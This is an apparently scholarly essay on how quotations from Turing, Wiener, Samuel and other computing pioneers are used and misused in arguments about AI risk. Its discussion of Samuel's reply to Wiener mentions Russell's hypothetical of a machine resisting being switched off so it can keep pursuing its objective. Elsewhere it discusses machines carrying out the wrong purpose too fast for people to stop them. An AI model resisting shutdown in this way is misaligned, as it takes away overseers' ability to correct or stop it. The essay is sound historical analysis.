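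Cold War defense spending also funded much of the research. *An introduction to the history of AI*, by the editors of a 2023 collection in the history journal *BJHS Themes*, states that early AI and postwar social science both received substantial money from the American defense establishment, often through nominally independent bodies such as RAND. The editors call AI "clearly a product of the Cold War", but immediately ask which Cold War they mean, since the period contained an arms race, a space race, a purge of suspected communists and a new kind of university. Their question is also a useful check on the historians' own case, because citing the Cold War does not explain a sentence of Wiener's until somebody shows which part of it he was talking about.

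Factory automation was closer to most people's lives. In 1949 Wiener wrote to warn Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, that automatic machinery could cause serious unemployment. In 1962 President Kennedy called maintaining full employment while automation replaced workers the major domestic challenge of the decade. The title of Wiener's *Science* article includes the word "automation". Concern about automation also helps explain Turing's remark about intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, which reversed the usual expectation that machines threatened manual workers.

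Turing was also taking part in an argument about minds and souls. In 1949 the Manchester brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a public lecture that he would not accept that a machine equaled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered him in his 1950 paper, which also addressed the theological objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul. His lecture of about 1951 has "heretical" in its title. In it, just before he spoke of the machines taking control, he said that building thinking machines would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced since Galileo's time. An audience that had followed this quarrel would have heard him, at least in part, teasing people who thought the human mind was beyond imitation.

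Turing died in 1954, a year before John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. A caption that calls him the father of AI is therefore a judgment about his later importance.

Restoring the setting therefore weakens the impression that Turing was addressing public policy, but strengthens it for Wiener. Wiener was speaking to a scientific committee on human welfare, at a time when governments were connecting fast machines to very large weapons, and such an audience would have expected a warning about policy from him. A critic who appeals to context in general is likely to overlook this difference, because the phrase "taken out of context" suggests that the context would always make the line milder.

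### Histories of AI without founders

Academic historians now writing about AI often have a different complaint, about which people its histories focus on. The Cambridge editors want to get past what they call "conventional origin myths", in which Turing invented AI in 1950 or a group at Dartmouth invented it in 1956. They choose not to focus on a small academic elite working with logic, statistics and digital computers. They instead follow the French philosopher Michel Foucault's method of genealogy, which traces many tangled beginnings without expecting to find a single origin.

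The editors center their history of AI on management rather than on the founders. They argue that historians should see AI as an extension of a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, when the verb "manage" entered English, and that the more familiar "Information Age" grew out of it. They ask who did the unacknowledged work that AI systems depend on, such as labeling data and mining minerals, and whose knowledge the systems' definitions of intelligence leave out. One contributor, Jonnie Penn, compares AI researchers' treatment of the mind with the colonial doctrine that inhabited land belonged to nobody. Another, Luke Stark, connects machine learning systems' inferences about people to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull.

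On this view, asking what Turing feared is a poor way to start a history of machines and control. People whom officials counted, sorted and supervised had experienced losing control to a system long before 1951, and a history that starts with four mathematicians leaves them out. The editors' complaint is a serious objection to the claim that the field's founders saw the danger first, but it doesn't show that anyone has misquoted the founders, and quoting every passage in full wouldn't answer it.

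It is also hard to reconcile with the older criticism of anachronism. Butterfield wanted historians to notice how the past differed from the present. The Cambridge editors look past the differences between several generations of AI technology to find "shared logics" of management and military organization in all of them, and some contributors trace these back centuries. The editors acknowledge this, and say their work is perhaps less a history in the traditional sense than a genealogy. But anyone who agrees with Skinner that writers in different periods were answering different questions should be as wary of a continuous line from sixteenth-century management to machine learning as of one from Turing to PauseAI.

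Other critics deal more directly with the quoted scientists. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025), an artist and researcher, surveys speculation about advanced AI and finds its sources in science fiction, religious longing and commercial interest. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI from von Neumann and Good to later writers, whose vision of a technological singularity is sometimes mocked as "the rapture of the geeks". Advocates make the idea respectable by tracing it to famous scientists, but Grba's history continues into science fiction and prophecy, which makes the same idea look foolish. Neither history settles whether a machine could improve itself in the way Good described.

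Grba also says that von Neumann considered the idea in the mid-1940s and "ultimately rejected it". If true, this would damage the advocates' case, but Grba takes the claim from two recent books and cites no text by von Neumann. The claim is also hard to reconcile with von Neumann's 1949 remark about an "explosive" building of automata, although he may have been thinking of something narrower than runaway intelligence. Unless a supporting text is found, the rejection has weaker support than the remark about a singularity, for which Ulam is a named witness.

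Fisher and Severini (2025) quote that remark in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the belief that AI is bound to transform society. They consider von Neumann's reputation as the first theorist of the singularity part of "Singularitarian lore", the tradition of people who expect such an event, and offer the American historian Henry Adams as an earlier candidate. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought. He expected the curve of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

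Fisher and Severini reject one precursor and supply another, so Canguilhem might have recognized his virus here. Their comparison with Adams is still helpful, because Adams was writing about technology in general and, judging by Ulam's summary, so was von Neumann. Von Neumann's remark seems to have more in common with what Adams wrote about coal than with Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine.

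Few scholars have examined the lines that advocates quote. Gonçalves and Proudfoot have worked on Turing's words, and Jones on the broadcasts around them. Fisher and Severini discuss von Neumann's remark, while Grba discusses the idea behind it and Good's version of that idea. The Cambridge editors object to histories centered on founders. Butterfield, Skinner and Canguilhem supplied methods but wrote about other subjects. An advocate who is told that "historians" have discredited the quotations can fairly ask which historians and quotations are meant.

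### What an advocate can answer

Some historians defend writing from present concerns, and Guicciardini (2021), in *Anachronism(s) in the history of mathematics*, observes that many have called anachronism inevitable or even desirable. The best-known defense, *Why I Am a Presentist* (Oreskes, 2013), is narrower than its title suggests, because Oreskes defends only one of the three kinds of presentism she distinguishes. She rejects substantive presentism, the belief that the past was much like the present, and methodological presentism, the study of recent events to explain older ones, such as using the Arab Spring to explain what caused the French Revolution. She defends motivational presentism, which means choosing a subject because it matters now, and she thinks all historians do this whether they admit it or not.

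Her example is Stanton Glantz, a statistician who made sure that a huge collection of tobacco company documents was properly catalogued because he wanted to reduce smoking. His motive came from the present, but scholars with quite different interests can use the archive. Muehlhauser's timeline of AI risk is a more modest example. He compiled it because he feared the danger, yet it includes Butler and Williamson, whose work contradicts any claim that scientists thought of it first. So a critic cannot dismiss a history merely because its author has a cause.

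But Oreskes's argument does not justify the campaign page, because she complains about histories by amateurs and working scientists that look for the predecessors who "got it right", and says that a historian should begin by assuming that the past was different.

A better reply from advocates is that an argument can stay the same in a new setting. No step in Good's reasoning toward an intelligence explosion depends on the Cold War or anything else about 1965. Someone who states those steps today is making Good's argument and can be right or wrong for the same reasons.

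Skinner seems to rule this out in his 1969 article, where he writes that classic texts "cannot be concerned with our questions and answers, but only with their own". Taken literally, that is too strong. If no question ever recurred, nobody could say that a later thinker had answered Turing, or refuted him. Butterfield himself started by assuming that even the people most unlike us are never absolutely unlike. Looking back in *Visions of Politics*, Skinner described his position more mildly, as a protest against ignoring the possibility that earlier thinkers had very different questions. Whether they did is something to check in each case.

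Pickavé, in *In Defence of Anachronism*, argues that historians of philosophy benefit from using present-day questions and concepts and can do so without anachronism. Frazer, in *The Ethics of Interpretation in Political Theory and Intellectual History*, goes further and says that reading a classic as a historical artifact and reading it for insights that still hold are different activities with different aims, so neither is a failed attempt at the other.

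Frazer's distinction helps advocates only if they accept what follows from it. Someone who reads Good for the argument can ignore what Good intended, but then Good's name does not make the argument any stronger. Saying that a founder of computing feared what we fear is a claim about the past. It depends on the name, and anyone who makes it has to answer the historian's questions about date, audience and intention. Many people who quote the pioneers try to do both at once, as the *Independent* article of 2014 did when it credited Good with a proposition that could have been defended without him.

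A critic who alleges anachronism must also show that the content differs, since the setting always does. Skinner did this with Marsilius, whose words resembled the later doctrine but had nothing to do with political freedom. The advocate should go first, because Oreskes is right that difference is the sensible starting assumption. He can do so by printing the full passage and saying what he thinks it has in common with the present worry. The critic must then name the difference. This is easy with von Neumann, because Ulam's sentence doesn't mention a thinking machine or anyone losing control of one. It is much harder with Wiener, because a machine that pursues the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it is a fair description of what many advocates fear now, even if the machine he had in mind was fighting a war.

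## The skeptics' case: rival pioneers and alarms that failed

Arthur Samuel was one of the readers Wiener was writing for, and he had written the checkers program that Wiener used as an example of machines escaping their makers' control. On 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, *Science* published Samuel's reply, which he called "A Refutation". Skeptics who quote it can make a stronger claim than the historians can, because they can cite a founder of the field who read Wiener's famous warning when it was new, knew the program better than Wiener did, and thought him wrong.

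Skeptics add that people have raised this alarm for sixty-odd years and nothing has come of it. They therefore see a record of failed predictions in the same history that advocates cite to show that the worry is respectable.

### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener had answered Samuel in advance. His article opened with the view, which he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines could not be original and that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". Wiener wrote that people took this to mean a machine must always stay subject to its maker, who could intervene at any time and change what it was doing. Many had therefore "pooh-poohed" the dangers and dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener thought this attitude should be rejected "in its entirety".

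Wiener did not credit machines with any mysterious power, and he allowed that people can perhaps understand every element of a machine's behavior "sooner or later". But he argued that criticism is useless if it comes after the damage, as when a driver sees a wall too late to brake. Even an operator who can reach the off switch may lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles work but give him no signals about his position. In a more everyday example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

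Samuel restated the claim that Wiener had rejected. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring an occasional malfunction. "Put in" can mean either "determined" or "foreseen". A programmer who tells a computer to calculate the thousandth digit of pi has determined the answer without knowing what it is. Samuel's claim is true in the first sense, but people can guard only against results they foresee. Wiener had granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, and denied only that they would always do so in time. This part of Samuel's reply therefore does not refute Wiener's argument.

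In his remark about the genie, Samuel also overlooked most of what Wiener had written. Wiener used stories about magic because the magic in them is "literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The story is horrifying because he gets exactly what he asked for. Samuel had some excuse for the comparison, since one of Wiener's genies does have a will of its own and has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees it.

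Samuel's account of purpose is better. Whatever intentions a machine seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. That is a fair reply to some of Wiener's language, such as his comparison of intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master, since a slave has wishes that nobody gave him. But by allowing for subsidiary intentions, Samuel concedes more than he seems to have wanted. A machine can derive an intention that its programmer never thought of and would have forbidden. In Russell's argument about the off switch, a machine resists being turned off because it could then no longer achieve its objective. Its resistance would be a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, and the machine would still be out of control. Russell made this argument decades after Samuel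 wrote, but anyone who quotes Samuel against Russell today should deal with it.

Samuel then wrote that the machine could not do "any of these things" until somebody had instructed it how to proceed. The extract does not show what "these things" were, but four years later he used nearly the same words to a journalist at *Fortune* about the most ambitious things a machine might do. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that Samuel expected people to write programs that would let machines change their own rules, program other machines, and even design and build more powerful ones. He had considered a machine that designs its successor a year before Good published his "Speculations". He was not alarmed, because he believed that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine will have, so man would,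 in Burck's summary, "necessarily be on top".

Even if that is true of the first such machine, it need not be true of later ones. People might have to show the first machine how to design a successor, but they would not have to show each successor again. Samuel's condition limits how the process can start, while Good's argument is about what happens afterwards.

Samuel ended by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions "are as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to find both absurd. But two of his most prominent colleagues, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, accepted something close to the second. They told Burck's readers that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, and that genes program people at birth. Samuel's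 dilemma therefore had little force against them. It also had little force against Wiener, since a machine without a will can still carry out the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it.

### The program that beat its author

The two men also disagreed about what Samuel's own program had shown. A game of checkers offers about 10<sup>40</sup> possible choices, far too many to search, so the program looked some moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. It calculated the score by adding up features of the position, such as the number of pieces on each side, after multiplying each feature by a weight:

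score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here each f is a feature and each w is its weight. A positive weight means that the feature is good for the player, and a negative weight means that it is bad. Samuel (1959) explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that people thought were relevant, but left their signs and weights "unknown and unspecified". After eight or ten hours of play, the program could beat him. Wiener's figure was ten to twenty hours, perhaps because he counted something besides playing time. Samuel was by his own account not a very good player, which makes the victory less impressive.

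Wiener wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He said they showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights behind their strategy, though he added that the list of features stayed fixed and that the machines played the endgame clumsily. Samuel's explanation, in Burck's article, was that the program had no knowledge that a person could not have, but that its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years.

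These accounts hardly differ on the facts. "Escape" is too strong a word if control means the power to stop or correct a machine, because Samuel could switch his program off or rewrite it whenever he liked. He had lost only the ability to predict its moves and to beat it. But his explanation supports Wiener, who had argued that a machine need not be more intelligent than people to act too fast for them to follow. Nobody can supervise, move by move, an analysis that takes a person years and the machine seconds, though in checkers this does no harm.

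The weights are an awkward case for Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. He put in a procedure for finding the weights, but not the weights themselves, and for some features he did not even know whether the weight should be positive or negative. He could reply that the weights followed from his procedure. But if "put in" covers anything a procedure might find, then nothing a machine did could count as evidence against his claim, and the claim offers no reassurance about what a machine will do.

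*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) attributes the past decade's progress largely to deep neural networks. It judges that progress closer to Wiener's program of the 1940s than to the 1956 Dartmouth plan to describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. People train these networks on data instead of writing out the steps the networks follow, so Samuel's claim about instructions now applies mainly to the training procedure and much less to what the system learns.

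### What Samuel conceded

Two years after the exchange, Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". But quotations of him tend to leave out an exception. He acknowledged to Burck that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which could act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells are connected to make a reasonable copy.

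Samuel thought the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, and that their ability to control a mechanical brain would grow with that understanding. Wiener had also tied control to understanding, and wanted the two to develop at the same pace. But Samuel expected them to do so automatically, because he assumed that nobody could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence.

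The assumption was reasonable for someone who had worked out each routine of his own program, but it was a guess about how future machines would be made. Burck's article already described an alternative, a machine called the Perceptron built by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell. It learned to recognize letters by strengthening its own connections when it succeeded. If people could build capable machines that way, they might not need to understand them first.

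Samuel wrote about Wiener again in March 1981, after P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", an essay Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, preserves Samuel's letter to Masani and several drafts of the comments. Samuel (1981) admitted that he had found it very hard to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much. He praised the essay as "level-headed" and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article, where he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In one draft, he called it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

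In another draft, Samuel complained that Wiener had underestimated computers. Wiener had denied that machines would soon transcribe speech or translate languages without human help. Samuel thought that the new miniature circuits had greatly narrowed the gap between computer and brain, and that people could "confidently expect the computer to invade many of the domains" that Wiener had considered closed to it. He feared that foreseeing this would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession.

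Samuel's views were consistent. He saw a more capable machine as a better tool, and he still objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also approved of Wiener's earlier view that a machine's dangers came from human stupidity and not from an independent will. But he no longer based his reassurance on machines being weak. He is therefore poor support for the claim that computers will never do most of what people do, since in 1981 he expected them to take over a good deal of it.

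### Wiener as a failed prophet

Many readers today encounter Samuel's reply through Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about new technology. Its essay on Wiener presents him as the forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The essay quotes Samuel against Wiener and concludes that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true", any more than Butler's had. It ends with a joke at the expense of present advocates: "this time — like last time — it is different".

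The essay gives the occasion of Wiener's lecture and the title of his article, and quotes him at some length. This is much more context than PauseAI's home page gives for Turing, but several of the essay's quotations are still misleading.

The quotation from Samuel stops just before his exception for malfunctions. Without that small exception, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" sounds like a law of nature. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of the essay, adds a comma after Wiener's name in "Wiener to the contrary", so Samuel seems to be addressing him. Today in Science History keeps the exception but omits Wiener's name, so a reader there can't tell that Samuel was replying to anyone.

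Pessimists Archive also leaves out the order of the argument. It reports Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in, but omits that Wiener had begun by quoting that claim and explaining why he rejected it. After Samuel's reply, Wiener returned to the social and ethical consequences of cybernetics in *God and Golem, Inc.*, with a preface dated August 1963.

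The Pessimists Archive essay drops the condition from another quotation. It has Wiener predicting an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" in *The Machine Age*, an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949 and never published. The journalist John Markoff, who wrote about the draft for the same newspaper, gave the whole sentence, which begins with "if". Wiener expected the cruelty if people combined automatic factories with the low value that the existing factory system placed on human beings. Pessimists Archive turns his conditional warning into a prediction with the same kind of cut that PauseAI made to Turing, but does so to say that the prediction failed.

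The essay may also misdate a quotation. It quotes Wiener as saying, in the 1949 draft, that autonomous weapons may win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. Nearly the same sentence appears in his 1960 *Science* article, where he was discussing learning machines trained on war games. The two versions differ only in "will" for "would" and "even of" for "even that of". Wiener could have reused his own sentence eleven years later, but it is more likely that the essay attributes a line from 1960 to the 1949 draft. The eight-page typescript of *The Machine Age* (Wiener 1949), which the MIT archives have put online, would settle the question.

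Even with the quotations corrected, it is hard to say which of Wiener's prophecies failed. In 1960 he wrote that the dominance of machines would come "nearer and nearer" if they became more efficient and worked at a higher level, but he set no date. He declined even to predict when a computer would play master chess, saying that he was no expert. An undated warning cannot easily be wrong, but it is also much less useful to an advocate who wants a successful forecast. Skeptics could also use Burck's view that people were unlikely to overlook a danger once warned of it. If he was right, a warning can fail to come true because people heeded it.

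Pessimists Archive says that Samuel's reply made Wiener look like "a conscientious Goliath" against "a Corporate David", which plays down the fact that Samuel was the one with a corporation behind him. Freethink illustrates the reprint with a 1960 newspaper page whose headline begins "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat". IBM had reason to want the public reassured. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the company's president remarked before a demonstration of the checkers program that it would raise IBM's stock by fifteen points, and it did. Advocates like to say that the early warnings came before anyone had a product to sell, but IBM already had computers to sell when Samuel gave his reassurance. IBM's interest does not make his argument false, though, and he held the same opinion in 1981, when he was at Stanford and had no computers to sell.

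### Wiener on both sides of one book

*Possible Minds* (2019), an essay collection edited by John Brockman, takes Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. Its contributors disagree about whether to fear AI. Stuart Russell named his essay after Wiener's 1960 phrase about the purpose put into the machine. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on AI risk, treated Wiener as someone who had warned early of the same danger.

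The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, cited Wiener in support of the skeptics. He thought the defense of an open society in Wiener's book conflicted with its dread of runaway technology, because a society with good channels of feedback notices what a technology is doing and corrects it through laws, norms and institutions. Pinker's evidence was that death rates from industrial, domestic and transportation accidents had fallen by more than 95 percent as governments and engineers learned from them. He ended with Wiener's remark that the machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it" and not from the machine itself.

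Pinker was more candid than most people who quote Wiener. He also quoted Wiener's fear of machines whose decisions people would not accept, so readers know that Pinker is accepting one part of Wiener's view and rejecting another. The closing remark is less decisive than he made it seem. An advocate can agree with every word, because giving a machine the wrong purpose is one of the things that people can make of it.

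He also called the fear of a literal-minded superintelligence "self-refuting". He argued that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be so foolish as to give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rearrange matter would not misunderstand a plain request, because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. But a few pages earlier, Pinker had insisted that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine might understand what people meant and still have no desire to do it. His point about testing survives this objection and is the better argument, but people can learn from an accident only if they live through it and have time to learn, and Wiener's sentence was about machines that leave no such time.

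Pinker's argument also fits awkwardly with Samuel's. Pinker explained purpose as a physical process of feedback, an explanation he credited to Wiener. Samuel thought that rejecting his own view led to absurd consequences, one of which was that human action is mechanical. A skeptic can cite either man to argue that machines will not want to rule us, but their reasons are hard to combine.

Brockman's other well-known doubter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was no more optimistic than Wiener. In his essay he complains about "the inhuman mess" that present machines have gotten people into. He read Wiener as a critic of harms that people already suffer, and besides being a skeptic he was also raising an alarm of his own.

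### Other patrons

Skeptics can also quote someone earlier than Samuel. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Mark Halpern used her next sentence, that it can do only what we know how to order it to perform, as a heading in The American Scholar. He argued there that a computer cannot think, and that this is why it is valuable, since it stores our thoughts in a form that a machine can carry out. Turing had answered Lovelace in 1950. He wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", and that it is a fallacy to suppose that anyone who knows a fact also knows at once everything that follows from it. That is also the best reply to Samuel, who wrote ten years later. Lovelace was describing one design that Babbage never completed, in notes that warned readers against exaggerated ideas of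 what it could do, so quoting her on neural networks takes her words far from their subject.

Mortimer Taube, a philosopher by training and an early figure in computerized information retrieval, published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* in 1961. His chief complaint, according to Bardi's *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (2024), was that AI researchers promised far more than they had shown. A main target was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program meant to imitate human reasoning. Taube had reason to complain, since Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

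Taube wrote that science turns into superstition when scientists accept explanations "merely on the basis that they could be true". Skeptics could use that line against the 2014 *Independent* article, which argued that no physical law rules out a machine that computes better than the brain. But Taube was attacking people who said that thinking machines were nearly here, and he worried about wasted public money. A person can also think a danger is only possible and still want it studied, as Good did. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* also has the fault that Canguilhem diagnosed. In it, Bardi treats a skeptic as a forerunner, much as advocates treat Turing, writing that Taube "foreshadows" the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and was an early precursor of the present movement for responsible innovation.

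Taube and Samuel also disagreed with each other. Samuel's phrase "neither a myth nor a threat" may have been a reply to Taube, who had put "myth" in his subtitle a year earlier. Samuel had built a learning machine and was proud of it, and he thought Taube was as wrong as Wiener, but in the opposite direction.

The technology investor Marc Andreessen lists John von Neumann among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The list gives only names, so readers have no quotation from von Neumann or reason for choosing him to check. Advocates of the AI-risk case also have thin support for citing him, but they can at least point to Ulam's recollection of a conversation.

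Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, has been cited for two opposite purposes. Pinker used him as an example of a false alarm, recalling that in 1976 Weizenbaum warned his class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. People now dictate messages to their phones, so Weizenbaum was wrong that surveillance was the only use, though not necessarily wrong to worry about it. Critics who prioritize AI's present harms cite him with respect, for arguing that people should not hand some decisions to computers even if computers can make them. They often regard talk of AI taking over as a distraction from those decisions. Weizenbaum is a good authority on why the harms they describe matter, but his concern with human judgment in 1976 is not evidence that the danger of AI taking over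 is unreal.

A skeptic could easily make a counterpart to PauseAI's home page, showing Samuel with the caption "pioneer of machine learning" above the words "it does not possess a will". The quotation would be accurate, and readers would probably conclude that the man who knew learning machines best had ruled the danger out. They would not learn that he conceded that a brain-like machine might act independently, or which domains he expected computers to invade. They might also suppose that his field agreed with him, although Burck found AI researchers in 1964 disagreeing "widely and acrimoniously" even about what they had achieved. Taube, whom a skeptic might put on the same page, had warned that "neither public acceptance nor academic respectability is any guarantee" that a scientific enterprise is sound.

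## Whether Turing was warning, joking or hoping

Turing died in 1954, about three years after he told an audience to expect the machines to take control, and readers have had to judge his tone from typescripts. Samuel, by contrast, lived long enough to explain himself, and was still setting out what he thought of Wiener in 1981. Advocates think Turing was warning his audience, some Turing scholars think he was joking, and one thinks he hoped clever machines would humble people who needed humbling. They all rely mainly on two short passages, one from the Manchester lecture and one from the BBC talk of 15 May 1951, and several of them conflate the two.

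### The last paragraph of the lecture

Turing's famous sentence closes a lecture that was mostly about something else. Turing began with the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and said that he would question it. He then described how people might educate a machine. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it by typing remarks to it, and would have two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. In time the machine would learn to recognize signs of his anger, and he would no longer need to "apply the cane". Turing came to the consequences only in the last paragraph, which runs like this:

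1. Assume, "for the sake of argument", that these machines are a genuine possibility.
2. Anyone who built them would meet great opposition, unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo.
3. Intellectuals would object too, because they would fear for their jobs.
4. They would probably be wrong, since they would have plenty to do keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard.
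5. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers".
6. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.
7. "At some stage therefore" we should have to expect them to take control, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon".

PauseAI's home page prints the middle of the seventh step and nothing else.

Turing did not doubt what he asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument". Earlier in the lecture he had contended that people can build machines that "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", and he spent most of his time defending that claim. He seems to have asked for the assumption because his listeners might not accept the claim. Cutting the phrase looks like the most serious omission because it turns a supposition into a forecast, but an advocate who restores it gives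 up less than a critic might expect.

The weak point in Turing's paragraph is the step from intelligence to control. Machines that never died and talked among themselves might out-think everyone and still run nothing, and Turing did not explain who would put them in charge or how they would take over. People who read the paragraph as a forecast tend to supply the missing step. One reader, in a note beside an online copy of Turing's lecture, credits him with foreseeing that machines would have "a survival instinct". He had written only that they would not die, which would help them keep learning but would not give them a motive.

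The short version also omits the joke about the intellectuals. In the text a journal printed in 1996, they are busy trying to keep up with the machines. The version Gonçalves quotes, from Copeland's edition, also has them "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". This version is funnier because professors are used to other people struggling to understand them. Without these lines, readers can't tell that Turing had particular opponents in mind.

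### What Butler's name adds

In the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveler finds a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machines. A treatise called "The Book of the Machines" had persuaded them that machines were evolving faster than people and would eventually rule them.

Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, uses the novel as a guide to Turing's tone. She writes that Butler was "ridiculing opponents of the machine age" and that Turing followed him in making fun of the fear. In Gonçalves's account, Butler was needling Darwin by suggesting that if life had somehow arisen from plain matter, then perhaps a complicated enough machine could be alive too. On that reading, the evolving machines pose a real puzzle, though Butler presents it comically. Since scholars disagree about whom Butler was mocking, Turing's reference to him is not enough to show that Turing was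 mocking people who feared machines.

Scientists of the time also cited the book in earnest. Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, reread it in 1953 and found the machine chapters "disturbingly prophetic", according to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). Turing had listed those chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper in *Mind*, a philosophy journal. His mother recalled that he was especially fond of the novel in his late teens, and thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He could also discuss it with his friend Nicholas Furbank, whom he later chose as his literary executor. Gonçalves points out that Furbank published a study of Butler in 1948, the year the two men met.

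The reference to *Erewhon* also suggests that "take control" probably meant gaining power without a revolt. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the treatise back to a letter Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In that letter he imagined people living comfortably under the machines, and probably better off "in his state of domestication" than man is in his "present wild state". In the novel he developed the idea that people and machines evolve together, driven by the market. Machines that gain power this way don't have to revolt, because people keep improving and tending them as long as it is profitable.

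Butler's version of machines taking control is closer to what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control. A reader who sees only "take control" quoted on a campaign page is likely to picture a rebellion. An advocate might find passive loss of control just as alarming, but it is a different danger from a rebellion.

### The pig and the rat

In the BBC talk, Turing did not mention Butler or say that machines would take control. According to Copeland's introduction to the talk, Turing's main aim was to defend the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. Most of the talk is about that. Near the end, Turing said that he had covered the rational arguments and should say something about "the irrational arguments". He believed that many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea".

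He then described the drawbacks. A machine that could think might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" In the lines Russell quotes, he went on to say that even if people kept control of the power switch, they would feel humbled. He added that a pig or a rat might supersede us in the same way, but we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer that we have stopped worrying. He said the new danger was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

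In the passage, which comes under "irrational arguments", Turing called it irrational to refuse to believe that machines could think because the idea was unpleasant. A skeptic could misread him as saying that the fear itself was irrational. A patient who rejects a diagnosis because it frightens him is also being irrational, but he may well be ill. Turing granted that the idea had unpleasant features, and he withheld the usual "grain of comfort", a promise that some human trait would always be beyond a machine.

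An advocate can misread the passage too. Turing mainly described people losing their rank as the cleverest species, which could happen while they still controlled the machines. His estimate of the timing is also easy to misquote. He said that if the danger "comes at all", it would "almost certainly" come within the next thousand years, but he didn't say how likely it was to come.

### Hearing a joke

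In *The Essential Turing* (2004), which he edited, Copeland wrote that the lecture ends with a vision of the future that is "now hackneyed", and that the BBC talk contains more of the same. "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff," he added, in the passage that Gonçalves quotes. Gonçalves takes him to be suggesting that the remarks were childish comedy. But "now hackneyed" describes how the idea looked half a century later, after many films about robots, and Turing could have been serious about something that later became a cliché. "No doubt" also often leads up to a "but". Gonçalves doesn't quote the next sentence, so the quotation alone doesn't establish that Copeland dismissed Turing's remarks.

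Proudfoot makes a fuller case. She hears "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge" in Turing's response to the panic of his day, and notes that he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. She also quotes "not astronomically remote", which works against a purely comic reading. But she makes Turing sound funnier than he was by rearranging his remarks. She presents the pig and the rat as his dry reply to newspapers that had protested at his remarks in the London *Times*, but he made those remarks in June 1949, almost two years before he mentioned the pig and the rat. She also has him joking that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power. In the talk, that clause begins "Even if we could", and Turing's point is that turning off the power would not save our pride.

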